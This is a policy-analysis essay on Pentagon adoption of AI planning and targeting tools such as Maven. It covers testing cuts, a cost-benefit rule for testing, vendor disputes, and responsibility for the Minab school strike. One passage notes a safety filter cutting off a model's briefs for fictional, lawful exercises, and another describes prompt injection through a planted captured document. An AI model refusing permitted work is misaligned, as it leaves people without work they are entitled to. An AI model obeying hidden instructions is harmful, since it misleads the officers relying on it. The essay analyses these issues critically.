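Measures of mission impact could fill this gap if officials choose them well. Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, has cited the 13,000 targets that US forces struck with Maven's help in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure measures activity, and it would be just as high if half the strikes had been unnecessary. For a planning staff, the AI office could record how much of the available time the staff left for subordinate units, how many tasks its order missed and how often it had to correct the order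 after issuing it. For comparison, the office would need the same figures from some staffs without the tool.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Under such a term, the military may use a model for anything the law allows, and the vendor can't add limits of its own.

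Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on keeping terms that bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

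In late August, a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the Pentagon's other actions were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded in September that the designation still applied because the Pentagon had also made it under a second law, and the federal appeals court in Washington, which had the case under that law, had not suspended it.

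The Pentagon holds that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes. Commanders can't easily plan operations if a supplier can veto how its software is used, and there is a democratic argument that Congress and elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and it may know of dangers in its product that the law doesn't yet address. The two sides could agree that a use was wrong and still disagree about who should be able to forbid it.

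Neither of Anthropic's limits would prevent a battalion from using a model to plan the defence of a bridge. The boundary is harder to draw when one platform both drafts plans and proposes targets, because someone has to decide when a weapon counts as "fully autonomous".

An "any lawful use" clause also doesn't guarantee that a model will do the work. In MA-Bench, a safety filter cut off some of Claude's briefs even though the exercises were fictional and legal. A buyer has to check for such refusals separately from the contract terms.

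The Pentagon has widened its list of suppliers. Officials had promised in December 2025 to add ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to GenAI.mil, so the dispute better explains why Claude is missing than why the other two were added in August. Michael said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved away from Anthropic, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. The Maven move suggests that the Pentagon can replace the language models inside Maven without replacing Maven itself.

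Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was a party to the dispute, and he didn't describe a test. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. But that official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as agents and access to email, so the remark is weak evidence of which model is better. Giving several models the same orders and hiding their names from the judges would be more useful than either opinion.

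### Vendors and the evidence about their own tools

In 2023, a volunteer team from Scale AI adapted a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The company built a planning model called Hermes, loaded it with doctrine and writing on deterrence, and trained the students to question it. The team then recorded the students' questions and held informal discussions with them. Jensen, who taught at the school, and Tadross, who managed Scale AI's defence accounts, concluded in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (2023) that the military needed to start integrating such models into planning.

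The article on Hermes states its writers' positions openly, calls the exercise a pilot and warns at length about hallucinations. But the supplier was involved in the tool, the training, the records and the article, and the article gives no comparison with students who planned without Hermes. Usage data from a vendor also supported the later Marine Corps trial. Vendor involvement doesn't always produce flattering results. MA-Bench, which came mostly from Scale AI researchers, found large gaps in every model's briefs. However, Scale AI also sells training data and evaluations, so poor scores aren't necessarily bad for its business.

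Vendors also place staff in headquarters. Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox* lists a $188,093 Army order for Palantir support to V Corps from March to September 2026. This support is normal for complicated equipment. But in a trial, a representative who corrects forty unit names the night before an exercise improves the result with help that most brigades won't have.

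There is a good case for close cooperation with vendors. Jensen and Tadross found that the company needed officers to explain their profession before it could build anything useful. Keeping vendors at a distance can also fail. A War College experiment paid for Donovan's licences but couldn't pay Scale AI to fix the faults that officers found, so Donovan's performance did not improve (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*).

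The safest arrangement is to let vendors build the tool, train the staff and repair what breaks in rehearsal, but only until the trial begins. Once it begins, the software should not change, and people with no stake in the sale should choose the orders and score the plans. White House guidance on buying AI, which GAO summarises, likewise says that agencies should evaluate tools on data the vendor can't access. The unit should keep its own complete usage logs, because a vendor that owns the logs can choose which numbers to report. The published account should also list the hours of vendor support each staff received.

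### Tools that units adopt for themselves

Some headquarters use tools that the force has not bought. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls this "shadow" adoption and gives the example of units that use language models to draft intelligence summaries. She compares it with the 1990s, when soldiers took consumer GPS receivers into the field before the military had arranged training or maintenance for them.

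Buyers can learn from shadow use what staffs want when no tool is required, but shadow use can also expose information. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, although they leaked data about who was communicating and when. In September 2024, Ukraine banned Telegram on state-issued devices. An officer who pasted an order for a river crossing into a public chatbot could reveal much more, including the plan itself.

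Informal use of AI tools also distorts experiments. Suppose an approved tool saves a staff two hours, but three of the ten staffs in the manual group use something just as good on their own phones. The measured saving falls to 1.4 hours, and the tool looks less useful than it is. Organisers should ask staffs afterwards whether they used other tools, and promise not to punish honest answers.

Kreps recommends giving units secure, approved tools for common tasks and having them report any others they use. The reporting may be difficult, since an officer who reports an unapproved tool admits to breaking the rules. Providing approved tools is more promising, as long as they are good enough that people don't use better ones at home.

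### Using wargames to write requirements

Wilcox and Pfaff propose that the Army try AI tools in wargames at its schools and use the failures to define what it should buy. This would put the requirement back near the start of the process.

One example is a week-long game held at the secret level in late May 2025. The AI tool Donovan couldn't do calculations, so it guessed movement times from its data when players asked for them. It also reasoned poorly about geography, and it remembered earlier exchanges only if users managed its memory. A buyer could respond to the first fault by requiring any tool to calculate movement times from the route and the speed of the vehicles, and to show its working. This requirement would have been useful, because AI drafts at Fort Polk still contained wrong travel times a year later.

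A wargame is better for finding out what a tool needs than for measuring how much it helps. A single bad movement table is enough to show that a tool needs a calculator, but it takes more than one good plan to show that the tool improves planning. Players also run into problems that a vendor would avoid in a demonstration.

The main risk is basing the requirement too closely on one game or one model. A theater headquarters planning a campaign has different needs from a battalion with eight hours to defend a bridge. Newer models can often pass calculations to other software, so a rule about how the tool must work could soon be out of date, while an accuracy standard such as "within ten minutes of the true time" would not. A different group should then test the product with a new scenario, because a vendor that has seen the first game can build a tool that does well only in that game.

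Wilcox and Pfaff expected a spring 2026 game for the new Western Hemisphere Command to set standards for evaluating AI tools. Those standards would help other buyers only if the War College shared them.

### Lessons from earlier purchases

GAO found that sharing of this kind was rare. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies didn't require it. Officials said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

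Some of the lost lessons came from failures. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey answers after deciding it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials didn't record any lessons from it, even though the department had other AI projects on suicide prevention.

Maven's officials at NGA learned from their purchases to give several vendors small contracts, so they could test the products before committing to larger contracts, and to write more specific terms on data rights. The Army rejected a vendor's proposal to license AI targeting software at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the planned fleet. Both cases would be useful to an officer negotiating licences for a planning tool.

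GAO recommended that the Defense Department require officials to collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared government repository. The department agreed. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is, but the lack of a requirement was department-wide. If the new policy also covers trials that ended without a purchase, buyers could learn which planning tools other headquarters tried and decided not to keep.

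## Testing before use, and the argument that speed matters more

If testers don't find a planning tool's faults before a headquarters relies on it, the staff may find them afterwards. American law requires realistic testing of large weapon programmes before mass production. Most AI planning tools come under weaker rules that officials can waive. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat delay as the greater danger.

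### Developmental and operational tests

Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change a product, to see whether it meets its specification. They might give a planning tool 500 old orders whose tasks experts have already listed, and count the tasks it misses. They would also check that it runs on the secret network and calculates travel times correctly.

In an operational test, outsiders would judge how an ordinary battalion staff uses the tool when it has eight hours to plan, a poor network connection and an order to hold a bridge against an enemy trying to take it. A tool can pass the engineers' tests and still fail this one. Suppose it finds 98 of every 100 tasks in an order, as its specification requires, and the officers like it so much that they stop reading orders themselves. If they used to miss one task in 100, they now miss two.

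Each service has its own organisation for such tests. In 1983, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) as an independent check on them. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, traces the decision to failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The office approves test plans, reviews results and reports to Congress.

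POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that the law requires operational testing for every programme above certain cost thresholds, and for any other that the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) or the defense secretary designates as a major acquisition. The director must also give Congress an unclassified report every year.

### Cuts at the test office

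In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work that the law didn't require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff or authorised posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians, so it was to lose about half its staff. Authorised civilian posts fell much further, from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts at 100 to 200 people.

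The list of programmes the office oversees shrank too, from 265 to 173 by GAO's count. POGO counts only programmes whose operational testing the office oversees, and reports a drop from 251 to 152. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

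Hegseth justified the cut by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but the Pentagon lost much of its independent check on them. Congress wanted that check because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to test it gently. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do what the law requires. GAO found that losing senior civilians weakened the office's standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

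The office sees little of what the Pentagon buys by its faster routes. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of "middle tier" programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests required by law, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Pentagon is likely to buy an AI planning tool by one of these routes. The office also has a shortage of skills, and DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* asks the department to recruit and train testers who understand AI.

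### Which rules reach a planning tool

A tool that costs a few million dollars is far below the thresholds in the testing law. An expensive one may not be covered either, because the Pentagon's rules for the software acquisition route don't treat programmes on it as major, whatever they cost. The director or the secretary could still designate a planning tool for oversight, but a test office that has just lost half its staff has little reason to take on extra work.

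A newer instruction on military software, which took effect on 8 September, comes closer. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that it requires each part of the department to assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its particular use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are good enough, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Most of the instruction concerns programmers who write code with AI, but "AI-enabled capability" seems broad enough to include a tool that drafts orders.

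The protection this gives depends on the benchmark, which the instruction appears to leave to the organisation that wants the tool. That organisation could require only that the tool produce an order in the correct format within ten minutes, a test almost any current model would pass. Requiring the tool to miss no more tasks than a trained staff would be far more useful, but someone would first have to measure how many tasks a trained staff misses.

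The strictest rules on military AI concern weapons. DOD Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. War on the Rocks explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some kinds need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before the weapon enters the acquisition process and another before the military fields it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy defense secretary can waive the second review in an urgent military need. Military lawyers also check whether each new weapon is lawful, for example whether a crew can aim it at a military target.

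A tool that only drafts plans doesn't select or attack anything, so it probably falls outside both the directive and the legal review of weapons. Lawyers may still review its plans. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that joint targeting doctrine calls for a legal review before a commander approves a strike. But a legal review of one strike plan doesn't measure how often the tool gets plans wrong.

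The boundary is hard to maintain when the same platform drafts plans and ranks targets, as Maven does. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. According to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they object that the current directive defines a weapon by what the munition does and overlooks the software commanding it.

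A list of targets can decide who dies even when a person fires every missile. But if all planning software counted as a weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to review even a program that formats orders into five paragraphs. A workable rule might base the level of review on the output, so that a tool that names particular things to strike would get the stricter review, while one that proposes where to put two companies would not. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a battalion plan that lists the buildings its artillery should hit first.

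### The missing update

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December. It may have finished one internally. If so, the defence committees should know, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify them of any change within 30 days.

Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update before Trump's order and that revising the policy made sense as the technology changed. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the haste. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered "targeting recommendations" as well as the weapons themselves (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If the update also covers targeting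 recommendations, part of Maven could come under the directive, though a tool that drafts a plan to defend a bridge would probably remain outside it.

### A new model every few months

If an army replaces the brakes on a truck, engineers can concentrate on testing the brakes because the engine hasn't changed. A language model has no separate part for reading orders or estimating fuel, and training a new version can change billions of numbers at once. A new release may therefore leave out fewer tasks than the last one but get more travel times wrong.

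This makes the approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, according to Kane, a former analyst at the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Chaudhry, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. The weapons directive already requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms differ substantially from those that officials approved, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Planning tools have no equivalent requirement, apart from the duty to keep monitoring benchmarks.

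The Army could do much of this by keeping a secret set of 100 orders with known answers and running every new version on it, which might take only an afternoon. Statistically, a model that got all 100 right could still fail about 3% of the time, which would mean 30 bad drafts a week if staffs gave it 1,000 orders a week. The test also wouldn't show how officers behave. They may check less when a version makes fewer errors, so that a larger share of the remaining errors gets through.

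It would make sense to run the automatic test on every version and repeat the full test with a battalion staff once a year, or after a major change. Kane and Chaudhry ask for both kinds of test. They want testers to check each new version for invented facts and for "prompt injection", in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads. An enemy could hide an instruction to ignore a ford in a document it expects to be captured. They also want experiments on how closely officers scrutinise the output when working at wartime speed.

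### Waivers and promises of assurance

In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate obstacles to rapid experimentation and fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing rule that isn't in a statute.

The board's power to waive requirements affects planning tools more than big weapons. The board can't excuse a major programme from operational testing, because the law requires it. But the September instruction on software benchmarks is the department's own policy, so the board could presumably waive it for a planning tool. The Department of War memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so a brigade that received a tool might never learn that officials had skipped a test.

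Congress has begun to require some AI testing. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI. The act also provides for a protected testing environment, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a committee to settle who is accountable for overseeing AI, according to Kane and Chaudhry. By August, they wrote, the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

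Under "assurance," NSPM-11 says AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term. A reliable planning tool would identify the tasks in a normal military order, and a robust one would still identify them if half the order were garbled. A steerable tool would plan for the commander's objective, and a controllable one would let the staff see what it was doing and correct it.

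The memorandum also gave the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods first, and they are published only "where appropriate", so the lack of public news since then doesn't prove that anyone missed the deadline.

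Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 names no office to carry out the assurance and directs no money to it. They see two candidates, DOT&E and the Pentagon's Responsible AI office. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. With so few staff, the office may not have time to apply even an excellent test method.

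Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, judge the memorandum more favorably. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the part about responsible use. The two assessments are compatible because Nguyen is mainly describing what the memorandum requires, while Horowitz doubts that the White House will do it.

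Testing can also speed up a purchase. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to align the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use digital models of the product and keep asking users what they think. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the department agreed with seven of the recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for its test plans to include a process for continuing user feedback.

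### The case for speed

In the January Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told his officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define the term. AI researchers use "alignment" for getting a system to do what people intend, so the phrase could cover anything from a model that resists instructions to one that flatters its user's plan. His conclusion follows if four premises are true:

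1. Military AI is a race, and falling behind in it is dangerous.
2. Approvals, including tests, slow the United States down.
3. Testing prevents less harm than the delay causes.
4. Using AI in the field exposes its errors in time to fix them.

Planning tools are a good example for defenders of this reasoning. While testers examine a new tool, staffs go on planning by hand or with an older model, and both make mistakes. If the new tool would have caught a missing task, the delay causes harm too, though nobody will trace that harm to the test. A planning tool also doesn't kill anyone directly, since officers read the draft and a commander approves it. If the tool performs badly, the Army can switch it off or restore the old version within a day, whereas it couldn't replace 100,000 defective rifles that quickly.

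Users also find problems that testers wouldn't think of, as the captains did at Fort Polk. And a long test may be worthless by the time it ends if the vendor has replaced the model. The argument for speed seems to me the stronger one for a tool that tidies up orders while an experienced staff supervises.

### Objections to each premise

Kane and Chaudhry accept that countries are competing, but think the military that spreads AI most widely will win, rather than the one that fields the newest model first. On that view, getting a dependable tool into every brigade matters more than giving a few headquarters the latest model. A defender of speed can reply that people learn a tool by using it, so starting early also helps it spread. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes whether a month's head start in planning software would change the outcome of a war.

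They also agree that many approvals are too slow. A security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported getting one in under six. But that process checks whether software would endanger the network, not whether it does what the vendor claims. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security check and keep an independent test of performance. This is their best point, because nearly all the delay they document comes from the security check. That delay gives little reason to drop performance tests, which the Pentagon barely has the staff to run.

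Some delays come from the department's shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, which waivers can't fix. Hegseth had ordered the seven leading AI projects to hold their first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. GenAI.mil, one of the seven, was in wide use by then, so they must mean the formal demonstrations. Nobody has explained the delay, but the waiver board's powers evidently weren't enough to prevent it.

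Their evidence that testing prevents harm is mixed. They cite the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew, after operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. The case is a good warning about trust, but as they acknowledge, the Patriot had been tested for decades, so it also shows that testing can miss a fatal fault. They also quote a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark tests what a model remembers, whereas a planning tool is given the order it works from, so the figures are a poor guide to how many tasks it would miss.

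Their claim that operators reject AI they don't trust is also doubtful as a general rule. Maven and GenAI.mil gained users quickly without much public evidence of testing, and a War College player defended a bad plan because a machine had produced it. Too much trust may be the more common problem, at least until a serious failure occurs.

The weakest premise of the argument for speed is that field use exposes errors in time. Staffs easily overlook a task that a draft plan leaves out, and if a battalion then loses its bridge, the missing task is only one of many possible explanations. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises a more basic problem: AI needs many chances to learn, but war is rare and unpredictable. A shopping website can learn from a million sales a day, while an army might use a planning tool for five years before finding out how it performs in a real invasion.

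Exercises against a live enemy can fill part of that gap, and the United States has had a real war to learn from in 2026. But people learn from use only if somebody records the errors. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody can tell how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. The latest public comparison dates from 2024, when Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Both figures may be badly out of date, and without newer ones the public cannot tell how accurate Maven is now.

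High speed also makes errors harder to catch. Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a careful check takes ten minutes, keeping up would take about 167 officers working without a break.

### When a test is worth the wait

A simple rule makes the disagreement more precise. Test first when

p × r × L > c × T

Here p is the chance that the tool has a serious flaw, r is the share of such flaws that the test would catch, and L is the loss if the Army fields a flawed tool. T is the length of the test in months, and c is the loss from each month of delay. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as money or lives.

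Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.6, L is 500 and c is 20. Testing first then prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × 500, or 30. A one-month test costs 20 in delay, so it pays. A three-month test costs 60 and doesn't. Changing one assumption at a time moves the limit a long way:

| Assumption changed | Expected loss prevented | Cost per month of delay | Longest test that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 6 weeks |
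| Serious flaws are three times as likely | 90 | 20 | 4½ months |
| Field use exposes flaws early, so L falls to 100 | 6 | 20 | 9 days |
| Delay costs ten times as much | 30 | 200 | 4 to 5 days |
| Staffs can use the tool in exercises during the test, which halves the cost of delay | 30 | 10 | 3 months |

Much of Hegseth's case therefore depends on field use exposing flaws early. A month of testing is too long if it does, but worthwhile if it doesn't. His instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" gives less reason to shorten testing than it seems to, because war increases the harm from a bad plan as well as from delay. If both increase tenfold, the longest worthwhile test is still six weeks.

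Very short tests are worthwhile under almost any assumption. A one-day automatic test that caught only a fifth of serious flaws would prevent more loss than it caused in every row of the table. Longer tests should catch more, but with diminishing returns. If three months of testing caught 90% of flaws instead of 60%, it would prevent an expected loss of 45, still less than the 60 lost by testing. The rule also depends on the Army fixing or rejecting a flawed tool. The model must also stay in service long enough for the result to matter, so a three-month test makes little sense for a model that the vendor will replace after two months.

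Nobody has published measurements of p, r, L or c for a military planning tool. MA-Bench and the Fort Polk rotation show that models make errors, but not how often a tool has a flaw serious enough to lose a battle. To estimate c, the Army would have to know how much better staffs plan with the tool, which a trial with a comparison group would measure. L is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the war. T is easier to choose than to measure, though the security authorisations show that work planned to take a month can take much longer.

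The variable r would be the easiest to measure. Engineers could build ten versions of a planning tool, put a serious flaw in five of them, such as ignoring fuel limits or dropping every task in an annex, and give all ten to testers who didn't know which were which. If the testers found four of the five in a week without rejecting any sound versions, the Pentagon would have a good reason to wait that week. If they found only one, the Pentagon would need a better test before it could say much about whether testing is worth the delay.

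## Who is responsible for a plan that AI helped to make

Even a well-tested planning tool will sometimes contribute to a bad plan, and then someone has to be held responsible. Suppose the battalion at the river asks an AI tool which buildings on the far bank its artillery should hit first. The tool searches an intelligence database and lists a barracks, but the barracks closed eight years ago and the building is now a clinic. A captain reads the list, the commander approves the plan, and the shells kill eleven patients.

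### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for the deaths could mean four different things.

Everyone whose act or omission contributed to the deaths is causally responsible for them, including the analyst who never updated the record, the company whose tool didn't show how old the record was, the captain, the commander and the gun crew. But not all of them are necessarily to blame, since even the gun crew, who caused the deaths most directly, may have done nothing wrong.

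In everyday military use, command responsibility means that commanders answer for whatever their units do. The term is narrower in international criminal law, where military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A commander cannot be guilty in this sense unless a subordinate committed a crime.

Legal liability is what a court can impose. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that an attack can break the law of war without being a war crime, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. American military law also has the offence of dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough. A captain who didn't check the list could face a court-martial if checking it was a duty the captain should have known about. The offence covers only uniformed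 personnel, so it wouldn't apply to a civilian analyst or the vendor's engineers.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences. A commander can lose their post without breaking any law, and a government can pay compensation without anyone explaining what happened. Software can contribute to deaths, but nobody can court-martial it or remove it from command.

### What the law asks of planners

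The three duties in the law of war that matter most here appear in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but as Just Security notes, lawyers widely regard its main rules as binding custom.

Distinction means attacking only military targets, such as barracks, and not civilian sites, such as clinics. If planners are unsure about a place that normally serves civilians, they must presume that it still does. In the American view, a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough, so disputes are usually about whether the belief was reasonable.

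Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. The staff must not shell an enemy observation post beside the clinic if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A tool can estimate how many people are nearby, but there is no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying the post would justify.

Precautions are the steps planners take to avoid mistakes and reduce harm. Planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Relying on an eight-year-old record when they have a recent satellite photograph would be hard to defend.

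The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Both the captain who compiled the list and the commander therefore have this duty, and neither can pass it to the tool. The question of who is responsible is coming up more often. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), militaries are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about targets, the use of force and the risk to civilians.

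### "A human approves every plan"

The standard argument is that AI only recommends and a person approves every plan, so that person is as accountable as before. Pentagon officials make this case for Maven. They stress that it doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

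A commander who uses AI has the same legal obligations as one who doesn't. But SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, concludes that decision-support tools affect the human role in targeting, as autonomous weapons do. Approval keeps its value only if the approver has time to think, understands the basis of the recommendation, can refuse it and leaves a record. Otherwise, the person who signed can be blamed but may not have made a real decision.

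Critics made a similar case to members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI increasingly helps identify targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, led by a House Democrat and a House Republican. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better guide to the critics' case than to the military's.

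### How much time the approvers had

The military argues that AI gives people more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). AI could well give officers more time to think. If a staff used to spend three hours of a four-hour job sorting reports, and a tool now does that in minutes, the officers could spend nearly all four hours on judgement. But a headquarters can also use the saved time to approve more targets.

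CENTCOM used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Strikes totalled 13,000 in 38 days. They also cite a book on Maven for a rate of 5,000 targets in one day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 5,500 targets by about 11 March, the twelfth day of the campaign.

The number of people who reviewed these targets doesn't appear to be public. The table is based on an assumed 20 reviewers working in parallel, each on one target at a time.

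| Period | Targets or strikes per day | One every | Time for each, working without a break | Time for each, working 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| First 12 days | About 460 | 3 minutes | 63 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All 38 days | About 340 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Rate cited from the book | 5,000 | 17 seconds | Under 6 minutes | Under 3 minutes |

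Half an hour may be plenty of time to review an airfield, but it is much tighter for a building in a town, where a reviewer might need to compare photographs from several years, search a public map and call an analyst. If an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander all had to review each target, each would have less than ten of the 29 minutes.

These figures could also be too pessimistic, because staffs prepare files on fixed sites before a war starts. With a week to review the first 1,000 targets, the same 20 people would have had more than three hours for each. It isn't clear how long CENTCOM had. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the administration, repeats Bloomberg's reporting that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February. By that account, staff had far less time to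 finalise targets than in earlier wars.

A thorough check would have been feasible with some notice. At an hour per target, 20 reviewers could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours of work each, or in much less if they concentrated on sites near homes, schools and hospitals. Delay can undermine an attack that depends on surprise, but staffs can verify most fixed targets, such as buildings, well before anyone orders an attack.

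### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that by mid-March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

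The best-supported part of the account concerns an outdated target record. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images show that it gained a fence, its own entrances and a sports field between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still listed it as military, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that record without checking it against current imagery, according to Just Security. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that at least some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

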